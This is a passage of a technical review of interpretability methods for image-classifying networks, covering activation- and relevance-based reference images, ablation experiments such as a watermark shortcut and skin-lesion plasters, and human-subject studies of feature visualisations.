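The new channels for clocks and cauliflowers also gave cleaner MACO pictures, though traces of cauliflower remained in the clock picture. The separation is incomplete because the two channels still share some incoming weights.

The split would preserve the network's output for any three groups of weights, including random ones, so the preserved output isn't evidence that the division is right. The activation measurements are better evidence, although they are somewhat biased towards the method. The researchers sorted the weights using a setting that maximised the difference between the new channels on the training photographs, which is close to what they then measured on new ones. They also left out photographs on which the original channel had little relevance.

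They chose the threshold of 0.5 by comparing it with WordNet, a database that records how closely words are related. Below 0.5, nearly all the pairs of classes had names with very different meanings. This is only a rough check, because strawberries and ambulances are also far apart in WordNet but share the colour that channel 457 responds to.

The assumption behind both methods, that different inputs mean different concepts, can also fail. Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel for "animal on branch" that receives relevance from lower channels for wood, feathers and fur. Photographs of birds and of furry animals could therefore activate it through different lower channels, although a person would give the channel one name. Hesse and colleagues tested their method only on one layer and on pairs of classes, and they present it as a proof of concept. Sparse autoencoders separate the meanings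 in a whole layer at once, but they only approximate the original activations.

### Who chose the channels and the names

VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers, and the comparisons between ActMax and RelMax cover a handful of them. Achtibat and colleagues chose channels that illustrate differences between the rankings, so their examples prove that these differences exist but can't show how many channels have them or how often RelMax leads to a better description. The average overlap between the sets covers the whole network, but it measures how many photographs the sets share, not how well people understand a channel.

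Selected examples don't show how common polysemantic units are either. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found them rare in networks trained on ImageNet, whereas Hesse and colleagues write that convolutional networks frequently learn them. The number of polysemantic units depends on the definition. A similarity threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would have excluded the channel for clocks and cauliflowers from the count.

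Achtibat and colleagues also named the channels themselves, and they say that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" come from their subjective understanding of the pictures. A label can be too narrow or too broad without anyone noticing, because someone looking for a common theme usually finds one. For the button channels, the explanation that one channel detects round buttons and another detects keys depends on the names, although the signs of the relevance don't.

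The researchers also include examples they found hard to interpret. For a lampshade, they couldn't clearly match several of the five most relevant channels to any part of the lamp. For a grey catbird, some channels had no clear theme, probably because the reference dataset contained only birds. For a koala, four of the five most relevant channels focused on the face, but it wasn't obvious what they detected there. The fifth seemed to respond to a tapered shape, but the researchers couldn't tell how that related to the koala.

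## Experiments that switch channels off or plant known features

If a channel's pictures all show fur and the channel is relevant for "dog", the network's confidence in that class should fall when the channel stops working. Ablation tests this by setting the channel's output to zero and running the same photographs through the network again. It measures the effect of removing the channel, which ActMax and RelMax pictures can't do because they come from the unmodified network. RelMax also depends on the rules for dividing up relevance, while ablation needs no such rules because the network calculates the new output directly.

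Ablation is better at showing that a channel matters than at showing what it detects. If the score for "dog" falls after a channel is switched off, the channel helped to recognise dogs, but it may have detected fur, a collar or a lawn. To test whether it detects fur, the researcher has to change the fur in the image, or replace the channel's activation with the value expected of a fur detector.

### The watermark on the safe

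Achtibat and colleagues used ablation to study how a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation (extra layers that rescale the activations) processed an ImageNet photograph of a safe. An ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the photograph, where there is a watermark. They then added up each channel's relevance within the band in the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers. Channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 had the highest totals.

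The ActMax pictures for channel 361 include spider's webs and whiskers, which suggest that the channel detects thin white lines. Its RelMax pictures mostly show written characters. None of the six channels' ActMax pictures suggested watermarks, so a researcher with only those pictures would have had little reason to suspect that the network was using text.

To find out how much the watermark mattered, Achtibat and colleagues zeroed the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band, one after another. At each step they recorded the network's confidence in the four classes it had originally ranked highest. They concluded that the channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, and that it must also rely on legitimate features of safes.

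This is reasonable for one photograph, but the experiment removed channels rather than the watermark. The network could depend on the watermark more than the result suggests, because the other 492 channels in the layer may still have carried some information about the text. It could also depend on the watermark less, because the 20 channels may also respond to thin lines on the safe itself. Painting over the watermark and running the network again would distinguish between these possibilities.

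The ablation also can't show whether channel 361 detects strokes or characters, because setting it to zero has the same effect in either case. A better test would replace the letters with meaningless scribbles of the same thickness and colour. If the channel responded just as strongly to the scribbles, that would suggest it detects white strokes, and "written characters" would only describe where the network mostly uses it.

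The other classes that use the channel also support this reading. Achtibat and colleagues started from channel 361 and looked for the classes in which it had the highest relevance. Besides "safe", these included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and photographs in all of them had similar watermarks. The channel was also relevant for "puma" and "spider's web", where its heatmaps marked the whiskers and the web, so it is unlikely to detect only characters.

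The reverse search is the study's most useful result. Like the RelMax pictures, it relies on relevance, but anyone can check the outcome by looking at the photographs. The lettering is white, thin and easy to miss, and people have no particular reason to look for text in photographs of mops, which may be why nobody removed these photographs from the dataset.

Deleting channel 361 to repair the network would remove part of the shortcut, but it could also make the network worse at recognising pumas and webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the affected classes separately.

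### Removing channels in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether relevance identifies the channels that matter to a classification. They randomly selected 250 photographs that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50 per cent. For each photograph, they ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer by relevance, set them to zero starting with the most relevant, and measured how much of the original confidence remained. They call this method filter flipping.

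A small number of channels turned out to be enough to undo most predictions:

| Share | Channels that hold this share of the positive relevance | Channels whose removal lowers confidence by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

Removing the least relevant channels first kept the network confident for much longer. Its confidence didn't fall below 15 per cent of the original value until only about four channels were left.

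The numbers in the second column are larger than those in the third partly because the channels with negative relevance stay in place. Suppose four channels contribute 6, 3, 2 and −5 to a score of 6. The first channel supplies only 55 per cent of the positive contributions, but removing it reduces the score to zero.

In the first and seventh convolutional layers, confidence fell more slowly as Achtibat and colleagues switched off the most relevant channels. They suggest that simple features such as edges are partly redundant, so other channels can replace them. In a ResNet34 trained on bird images, one layer received about 0.6 per cent of the relevance on average, and the network kept over 80 per cent of its confidence after they switched off every channel in that layer. The network's skip connections make this possible. Switching off channels had a much larger effect in a layer that received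 about half of the relevance.

These results are good evidence that LRP can rank the channels in one photograph by importance. RelMax instead ranks photographs for one channel. If an attribution method mistakenly multiplied every relevance on one photograph by ten, filter flipping would still remove the channels in the same order and would not detect the mistake. But that photograph could rise to the top of the RelMax ranking for many channels.

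The experiment also doesn't compare relevance with activation. A direct test of RelMax would take one channel, collect the photographs ranked highest by each measure, and set the channel to zero for both groups. If RelMax finds the photographs on which the network uses the channel, the score for the chosen class should fall further on the photographs ranked by relevance than on those ranked by activation.

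Achtibat and colleagues use filter flipping to support their claim that channel 350, which ranked 27th on the ambulance photograph, made no significant contribution there. Removing the top 20 channels eliminated almost all of the model's confidence. This shows that channel 350 has little left to affect once the 26 channels ranked above it are missing, but not what would happen if it alone were missing, which would be easy to test.

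### Bare skin and sticking plasters

Achtibat and colleagues contrast the safe with a photograph of a surfer that VGG-16 classifies as "swimming trunks". Several of the relevant channels respond to bare skin rather than to the trunks. When the researchers successively removed the 20 channels with the most relevance on the surfer's skin, the network's confidence dropped quickly. They take this to confirm that the network relies on an accidental cue.

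The choice of layer may partly explain the contrast. The skin channels are in the last convolutional layer, where removing the 20 most relevant channels cuts confidence by 95 per cent on average. If the channels most relevant on the skin are also among the most relevant overall, removing them should cut confidence steeply whatever they detect. The watermark channels are three convolutional layers earlier, and in the other experiment, confidence fell more slowly when channels were removed from earlier layers. A fairer comparison would use the same layer for both photographs and remove channels that are equally relevant on the trunks.

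A study of skin lesions avoids some of these problems because it changes the feature itself. Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on the ISIC 2019 dataset, in which many photographs of lesions also show coloured sticking plasters. Channel 248 in the last convolutional layer had pictures of colourful plasters and was the most relevant channel in its layer for one such photograph. To test whether plasters affect the diagnosis, the researchers copied the activations of a plaster into the network while it was processing a photograph without one:

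Z(α) = Z + αM ⊙ (Z_p − Z)

Here Z is the block of activations for the photograph without a plaster, and Z_p is the block for the photograph with one. M is 1 at the positions the plaster covers and 0 elsewhere. As α rises from 0 to 1, the activations at those positions change gradually from one photograph's values to the other's.

They did this for 160 randomly chosen photographs. On average, the output for melanocytic nevus, a benign mole, rose more than any other, while the output for melanoma fell the most. In some cases the diagnosis changed. They also did the reverse with 25 photographs that contained plasters, replacing the activations there with average values from a photograph of plain skin. This lowered the output for the benign mole.

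Together, the two experiments are more convincing than switching channels off, because they change the feature in both directions and use activations that the network produces for real photographs. A block of zeros may be unlike anything the network normally processes. The result is also worrying for a medical classifier, because a plaster next to a melanoma could make the lesion look benign.

However, the researchers copied the activations of all channels at those positions, so the experiment tests the effect of plasters rather than whether channel 248 is named correctly. Channels 248, 506 and 331, whose pictures all suggest plasters, became more relevant when the plaster appeared. That fits their names, but testing channel 248 by itself would require copying only its activations.

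### How much the top images cover

All these studies interpret a channel by looking at a few images from the top of a ranking. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used ablation to measure how much of a channel's effect such images account for. They switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and ran it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each photograph, they calculated the impact of the channel as

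I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is the change in accuracy that the channel causes on that photograph, divided by the network's total number of correct answers. ΔL is the change in loss on that photograph, divided by the total loss. Loss increases as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Suppose the network gets 40,000 photographs right and has a total loss of 36,000. If a channel turns one wrong answer into a right one and lowers the loss on that photograph by 0.9, then ΔAcc is 1/40,000 and ΔL is −0.9/36,000. Both are 0.000025 in size, so the impact is also 0.000025.

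They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel, added up the absolute impacts of those at the top, and divided by the total for all the photographs. The averages over the whole network were:

| Photographs | Share of the dataset | Share of the channel's effect | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
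| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

The top 15 photographs matter much more than average ones, but they are so few that they account for only about 0.25 per cent of the effect. The effect is more concentrated in the top photographs in later layers. The top 100 account for 2.0 per cent of it in the last block of layers, compared with 0.3 per cent in the first layer.

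The figure of 0.258 per cent is less damaging than it sounds, because 15 photographs out of 50,000 could account for much of a channel's impact only if the channel did almost nothing elsewhere. Even if each of the 15 had a hundred times the average impact, together they would account for only 3 per cent. The 15 photographs can still be representative if the others that the channel responds to show the same thing. For example, 15 photographs of dogs may be enough to describe a channel that responds to dogs in 5,000 photographs.

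Oikarinen and Weng found examples of both cases in the last block of layers. Channel 140 responds to birds over most of its range, though the kind of bird varies with the strength of the activation. Channel 136 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. A researcher who looked only at its top pictures would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dogs.

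Switching a channel off by setting it to zero may also spread the measured effect over more photographs. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 on dogs and 0.4 on everything else. The later layers may treat 0.4 as the channel's normal level, but setting it to zero changes their input for every photograph, including those without dogs. Replacing the activation with its average would reduce this problem, and Oikarinen and Weng do so in another part of their paper.

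RelMax also keeps only a few images, so the same arithmetic applies. It favours photographs with high scores, and removing a channel often makes little difference to accuracy or loss on those. Its top 15 may therefore not account for a larger share of the effect, even though RelMax selects photographs by the channel's contribution to an output.

In a choice between two classes, removing a channel might lower the score for the correct class by 0.7. If the network had given that class a probability of 99.9 per cent, the probability falls to 99.8 per cent and the loss rises by 0.001. If the probability was 50 per cent, it falls to 33 per cent and the loss rises by 0.41. The channel contributes the same amount to the score in both cases, but its effect on the loss is about 400 times as large in the second. RelMax could therefore do worse than ActMax on this measure and still correctly identify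 the photographs on which a channel contributes most to the score.

Ranking separately for each class partly solves the coverage problem. A channel that helps to recognise 20 classes would have 160 pictures instead of eight, and these would be more likely to include both the snowmobiles and the dogs.

### Replacing a channel with its description

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a channel as a weighted sum of concepts that fits its whole range of activations. The description of channel 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the photograph contains that thing. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, can estimate these probabilities, so the description predicts the channel's activation for any photograph.

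This makes it possible to test the description by intervention. The researchers replace the channel's real activation with the predicted one and see how much the network's loss changes on photographs they hadn't used to find the description. They compare this with replacing the activation by its average:

score = 1 − (total change in loss with the prediction) / (total change in loss with the average)

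If using the average changes the loss by 0.4 and using the prediction changes it by 0.1, the score is 0.75. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a description no more useful than the average scores 0.

They compared their method with three others that produce short descriptions automatically. MILAN describes the 15 most activating images, CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, and Network Dissection matches the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations at individual positions with labelled regions. For the last block of ResNet-50, the average results were:

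| Method | Correlation between predicted and real activations | Score after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation with SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Descriptions based on the strongest activations gave predictions hardly better than the average activation. The new method scored 0.073, more than three times as high as the best of them but still close to zero. Related SigLIP models both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, which could have given the method its advantage, so the researchers repeated the test with a model from another family making the predictions. The method still scored higher.

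These scores are a reason to be cautious about names such as "fur" or "round buttons", which may fit all of a channel's top pictures without letting anyone predict how active the channel will be on an ordinary photograph. The scores are stronger evidence against the descriptions than against the pictures, though. A person who looks at eight masked pictures may notice a texture or an angle that a short description leaves out, and might predict the activations better than SigLIP does from the words.

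### Planted triggers

Nobody knows in advance what a channel in an ordinary network detects, so researchers who use ablation have no known answer to check their results against. They can instead plant a feature during training and then check whether a method reveals it. Achtibat and colleagues planted a black border for their experiment with people. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

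Researchers implanted 12 trojans of three types. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer when a certain trigger appears in the image. They chose triggers that people can recognise, and judged each tool by whether it helped people discover them. They first tried 16 attribution tools, mainly to show how difficult the task was, and then evaluated seven methods that synthesise features.

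In presenting the benchmark, Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often justify interpretability tools as a way to understand how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but have rarely used them to find faults nobody knew about. They think this is partly because many tools analyse the network on a particular dataset. Feature synthesis doesn't depend on a dataset, so it could in principle reveal a trigger that appears in none of the available images.

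Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 on forks and 10 on a small printed symbol planted as a trigger. If the researcher's photographs don't contain the symbol, the most activating ones will show forks, and RelMax will miss the symbol too. Gradient ascent might find the symbol, since the activation keeps rising as the symbol takes shape, but it could also end in a different pattern that activates the channel. An attribution map can highlight the symbol only if the researcher already has an image that contains it.

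The watermark study suited RelMax because the watermarks were in the photographs it ranked. It is arguably also a rare case of a tool finding a fault that nobody had planted. Selecting images from a dataset can be a good way to find faults in that dataset, but finding a trigger that someone has deliberately kept out of it requires synthesis or a different set of images.

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a trigger, so they can count how often a method succeeds instead of relying on their interpretation of a picture. But a method that finds triggers well may not be equally good at explaining ordinary channels, because a recognisable trigger that reliably changes the model's output is probably easier to describe than a weak cue spread over many channels. The benchmark also measures whether people discover the trigger, so a method could succeed without correctly explaining any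 single channel.

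## Experiments with people

Researchers make feature visualisations for people to look at, so an obvious test is whether people learn anything true from them. A clear picture can suggest the wrong feature, so most of the experiments ask people questions with known answers, give them pictures as help, and count the correct answers. The questions are usually about a unit's activation, but Achtibat and colleagues had people judge what influenced a network's decision.

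### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced a task that later experiments have reused. It works like this:

1. The researchers pick a channel and rank a set of photographs by the channel's average activation.
2. The participant sees nine images that excite the channel strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that excite it least on the other. These reference images are either real photographs or synthetic pictures.
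3. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant clicks on the one that should excite the channel more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

The task needs no technical knowledge. The researchers told participants without a background in the field that a computer program had "favourite images" and asked them to pick another of its favourites.

Someone who guesses is right half the time, so raw accuracy overstates how much people know. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which makes k twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 80 per cent then means knowing the answer in 60 per cent of trials. The model is crude, but it makes the experiments easier to compare.

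In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the classifier on which Olah and colleagues had developed their recipe for synthetic pictures. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures from that recipe, 92 per cent with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, and close to 50 per cent without any reference images. After correction for guessing, they knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with synthetic pictures and 84 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

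In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels, the researchers varied how many reference images people saw:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Extra images helped much more when they were photographs than when they were synthetic. This may be because the main weakness of a photograph is that it contains irrelevant things, which more photographs help rule out. If nine photographs all show birds and only two show branches, the channel probably responds to the bird rather than the branch. Several synthetic pictures of the same channel may just repeat the same puzzling pattern.

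Thirteen of the 23 people had no experience with convolutional networks, and they did about as well as the experts. Channels that researchers had chosen for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So neither untrained participants nor an unlucky choice of channels seems to explain why synthetic pictures did poorly.

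Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants were also tested on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test, since people mostly want to know how a network behaves on them. If synthetic pictures really isolate what excites a channel, they should help with photographs too. This reply is convincing for predicting activations, but matching photographs with photographs can also make the task too easy. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' ears, and the two new photographs show a dog and an empty sky. A participant who thinks the channel responds to whole dogs, fur, or animals in general still gets the answer right.

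The researchers chose the most extreme photographs to find out how well people could do at best, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme ones. They were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. Four participants said that their gut feeling was more reliable than thinking it over. People can apparently do well on this task without being able to name the feature, so an accuracy of 92 per cent doesn't mean that they would label features correctly 92 per cent of the time.

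### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthetic pictures is that they separate what excites a unit from what merely occurs alongside it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this argument with a task in which recognising the right kind of object doesn't help.

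Researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed one patch where it reduced the channel's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Both copies might show the same dog, so participants had to know which part of the dog excites the channel.

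The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed the answers of 250 who passed attention checks, 50 for each of five kinds of reference image. Everyone judged 18 channels.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

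Participants did better with reference images than without them, but the kind of image made no real difference. Corrected for guessing, the estimated share of answers they knew was 20 per cent without reference images and 34 per cent with synthetic ones, so the synthetic images supplied the answer in about one trial in seven.

Simple rules that ignore the channel came close to this score. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered scored 63 per cent, and so did always choosing the copy whose patch hid the area with less contrast. Carelessness can't explain the participants' low scores, because two of the researchers, who had designed the task and answered every question, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the paid participants.

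These results count against the claim that synthetic pictures are especially good at showing causes, but photographs didn't have the clear advantage they had in the earlier task. Photographs seem to be very good at showing what sort of scene excites a channel, but no better than synthetic pictures at showing which part of the scene excites it.

The blurred photographs resemble RelMax's masked reference samples. Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything except the square that excited the channel most, which should have shown participants exactly where to look, but these photographs didn't help them more than whole ones did. This is some reason to doubt that masking always makes reference samples more informative, although a square is much cruder than a mask that follows the relevant pixels.

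The size of the patch also limits what the experiment can show. Each side was 40 per cent as long as the image's, so the patch covered 16 per cent of the area, which may be enough to hide a dog's eyes and snout together. Knowing that a channel responds to eyes and not snouts might then not help a participant. Accuracy tended to rise when the two patches' effects on the activation differed more, so some of the low average comes from trials where there was little difference to notice. Accuracy also varied a lot between channels. Participants did well on a channel that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but worse than chance on one in an early layer.

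### Larger and newer networks

All these results come from one fairly old network. There were reasons to hope that newer ones would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it may be able to give each feature its own unit instead of having one unit respond to several. Networks trained on more data also make mistakes more like people's, which could mean they use features people recognise.

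In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. They collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk, covering 767 randomly chosen units. About 30 people judged each unit with each kind of reference image. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of the roughly one million in ImageNet, and another was trained to resist adversarial examples.

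People scored about 80 per cent with photographs for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate ones weren't easier to interpret, and with synthetic pictures they tended to be harder.

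Photographs again helped people more than synthetic pictures, whichever network the pictures came from. The network that resists adversarial examples came closest to being an exception, though photographs were still far more helpful for it. People did much better with its synthetic pictures than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with those of any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the explanation that noise in synthetic pictures is related to adversarial examples. If tiny changes to the pixels can't easily excite a unit, gradient ascent has to make larger changes.

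The comparison between networks is safer for photographs than for synthetic pictures, because ranking photographs doesn't depend on synthesis settings. Researchers had worked out most of these settings on GoogLeNet, so other networks may have had worse pictures because the settings didn't suit them. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the number of steps and the reward for diversity for each unit until the pictures reached comparable activations. They couldn't revisit every setting, and they knew of no generally accepted way to synthesise pictures for vision transformers.

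The 80 per cent is also a best case, since it comes from the most and least activating photographs in the dataset. The researchers report that scores drop dramatically for less extreme ones. This suggests that the top nine images are a poor guide to ordinary activations, which agrees with the ablation results of Oikarinen and Weng.

The experiment can't rule out that larger networks are easier to understand in some other way, such as through combinations of units. The largest network tested had 89 million parameters, and vision models have since become far larger. Still, size and training data varied more than tenfold across these networks with no visible benefit, so there is little reason to assume that the units of a bigger model will be easier to understand.

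### Newer synthetic pictures

The synthetic pictures in these three experiments came from methods based on the 2017 recipe. Newer methods produce pictures that look much better, which raises the question of whether people also learn more from them. Görgün and colleagues ran two studies comparing VITAL with other synthesis methods. VITAL produces images whose activations inside the network resemble those of real photographs.

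In the first study, 58 volunteers completed three tasks:

- They saw the name of a class and rated how well each method's picture reflected it, from 1 to 5.
- They saw image patches that strongly excite a unit inside the network, and rated how well each picture matched them.
- They saw a picture with no other information and described it in a word or a short phrase.

In the two rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) as the other methods. For the third task, the researchers used a language model to measure the similarity in meaning between each description and the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods. Even the bottom 5 per cent of its pictures had a similarity of nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

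Describing a picture without hints is the best of these tasks, because people can't use the name to convince themselves that they see a tiger. But all three tasks favour recognisable pictures, which may not explain the network. A perfect drawing of a tiger would do well in the first and third tasks even if the network's "tiger" neuron responded only to stripes. The second task is a closer test of the unit's real behaviour, but VITAL has an advantage when people judge the resemblance, because it builds its pictures of inner units from the statistics of patches chosen in the same way.

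In the second study, 42 people took a multiple-choice test on four class neurons and nine units inside a ResNet50. They also rated their confidence, with a maximum of 3.

| Method | Correct, class neurons | Correct, inner units | Confidence, inner units |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – | – |

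DeepInversion, which also uses statistics from inside the network, makes pictures only for classes. The percentages for inner units are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 120 would be correct with VITAL and 112 with MACO. If the two methods were equally good and all the answers were independent, a difference of at least eight correct answers would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

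The gap is surprisingly small given the ratings in the first study. People gave MACO's pictures far fewer high scores, yet people who used such pictures to answer a question were right almost nine times out of ten. The two studies used different units and participants, so this contrast is only weak evidence, but it suggests that ratings overstate how much more people learn from the pictures they prefer.

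Neither study included real photographs as a competing explanation, and nor did the ratings of EnergyDPS. These studies are therefore decent evidence that synthesis has improved since 2017, but they don't show whether it now works as well as showing people the top nine photographs. That matters for VITAL in particular, because anyone who uses it has already collected the photographs.

### The black border

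Most people want to know why the network gave its answer, and a unit's activation is only indirect evidence of that. Achtibat and colleagues tested that question more directly, using a cue they had planted.

They took two copies of VGG-16 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained each further. For one copy, they added a thick black border to the training photographs of 30 randomly chosen classes, so that the border became a useful clue to the class. For the other, they added the border to every photograph, which made it useless as a clue. They then gave both networks new photographs with borders.

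Cropping the border off the photographs in the study confirmed that the training had worked. It lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2 per cent on average, and by at least 20 per cent for every photograph, but changed the second network's score by less than 2 per cent. The researchers therefore knew the right answer for each photograph without relying on any explanation method.

The participants were 125 people on Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and said whether the border had influenced the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

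Four groups saw an ordinary heatmap, made with a different method for each group (Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM or LRP). Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients for each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. SHAP hides regions of the image in many combinations and averages the effect of each region. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the channels of a late layer and produces a coarse map. The fifth group saw the CRP explanation, which showed the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer. Each channel came with its own heatmap, a masked copy of the photograph, masked reference samples chosen by RelMax, and a short label.

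| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With CRP, people recognised the border's influence in 89.1 per cent of the cases where it mattered (the true positive rate) and correctly dismissed it in 72.6 per cent of the cases where it didn't (the true negative rate). The figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, and 53.7 and 49.7 per cent for Integrated Gradients, which is close to chance. CRP's advantage over every other method was statistically significant.

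Still, 72.6 per cent leaves quite a few false alarms. Each group judged 175 explanations from the network that ignored the border, and the CRP group wrongly blamed the border in 48 of them. An engineer who used these explanations to look for faults would sometimes try to repair a network that had nothing wrong with it.

The ratings didn't track accuracy. People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although their accuracy was about what guessing would give. People who saw CRP gave the lowest ratings for clarity, and the researchers suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some of them. Both differences were small, since CRP was 0.9 points behind Integrated Gradients on confidence and 0.8 points behind Grad-CAM on clarity. But if the researchers had only asked which explanation was clearest, they would have picked LRP, with which people were right 56.6 per cent of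 the time.

### What made the difference?

The comparison between CRP and LRP is the most useful one because both use the same rules to pass relevance backwards. The 24 extra points of accuracy must therefore come from how CRP divides up the relevance and from what it shows beside the heatmaps.

Ordinary heatmaps did a little surprisingly badly here, since the border is always in the same place and knowing where the relevance lies should be nearly enough. This may be because people had to judge amounts. The border was 9 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image, or about 15 per cent of the area, so even a heatmap that spread relevance evenly would put 15 per cent of it on the border. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that heatmaps sometimes marked the border strongly for the network that didn't use it, so participants had to decide how much red on the border showed that a network was using it. With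 CRP, they could check whether one of the four channels seemed to be about borders, which is easier.

If that is right, the reference samples probably helped, since they show that a channel is about borders. But the experiment doesn't prove it, because the CRP group also received separate heatmaps for each channel and labels, which the other groups lacked. The heatmaps alone might have been enough. The labels are a more serious problem, because if one mentioned a frame or an edge, a participant could have answered correctly without looking at the pictures. The researchers generated the labels with MILAN, a program that describes a unit in words, and corrected them by hand where they thought it necessary.

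The experiment also doesn't show that RelMax is better than ActMax, because no group saw reference samples chosen by activation. I expect the two would do about equally well on this task. A channel that detects black borders should be strongly active on photographs with black borders, and in the first network it is also relevant on those photographs. The choice of ranking matters more for a channel like 350 in VGG-16, where the two methods found noticeably different photographs.

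One could separate these explanations with three groups of people who all see the same channel heatmaps without labels. The first group would get no reference samples, the second would get samples chosen by ActMax, and the third would get samples chosen by RelMax. Comparing the first group with the other two would show whether samples help, and comparing the ActMax and RelMax groups would show whether the selection method matters.

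The instructions also told participants about the border, whereas someone who inspects a real network usually doesn't know which accidental cue it has learned. Achtibat and colleagues mention this limitation, along with the participants' varying technical knowledge. The study therefore supports CRP as a way to check a suspicion, but it doesn't show whether people would come up with the suspicion themselves. That is a harder question, and closer to the one Casper and colleagues asked with their planted triggers.

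### Predicting an activation is not explaining a decision

The two-photograph task is well tested and cheap to run, but it would favour ActMax in a comparison with RelMax. The correct answer is by definition the photograph with the higher activation, and ActMax selects its examples by activation. This advantage has little to do with which method explains the network better.

In the earlier example with invented colour weights, a channel responded slightly more to green than to yellow, but the network used it to detect yellow. Someone shown green reference samples would correctly say that green excites the channel more. Someone shown yellow samples from RelMax would probably get this wrong, but would better understand what the network uses the channel for.

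Conversely, a person may predict a channel's activation perfectly and know nothing about the decision, because the later layers might not use the channel for that class, or might use it as evidence against the class, as with the button channels in VGG-16. Good scores on the two-photograph task are evidence that people understand what excites a unit, which is necessary for many explanations but not sufficient for any of them.

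A fairer test would show participants a channel's reference samples and the same two photographs, then ask which photograph's "ambulance" score would fall more if the channel were switched off. The researchers could find the right answer by ablation, without relying on LRP. If RelMax shows how a network uses a channel in practice, people who see its samples should do better on this test than the other participants, even if they do worse on the original one.

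## Consistency checks and mathematical limits

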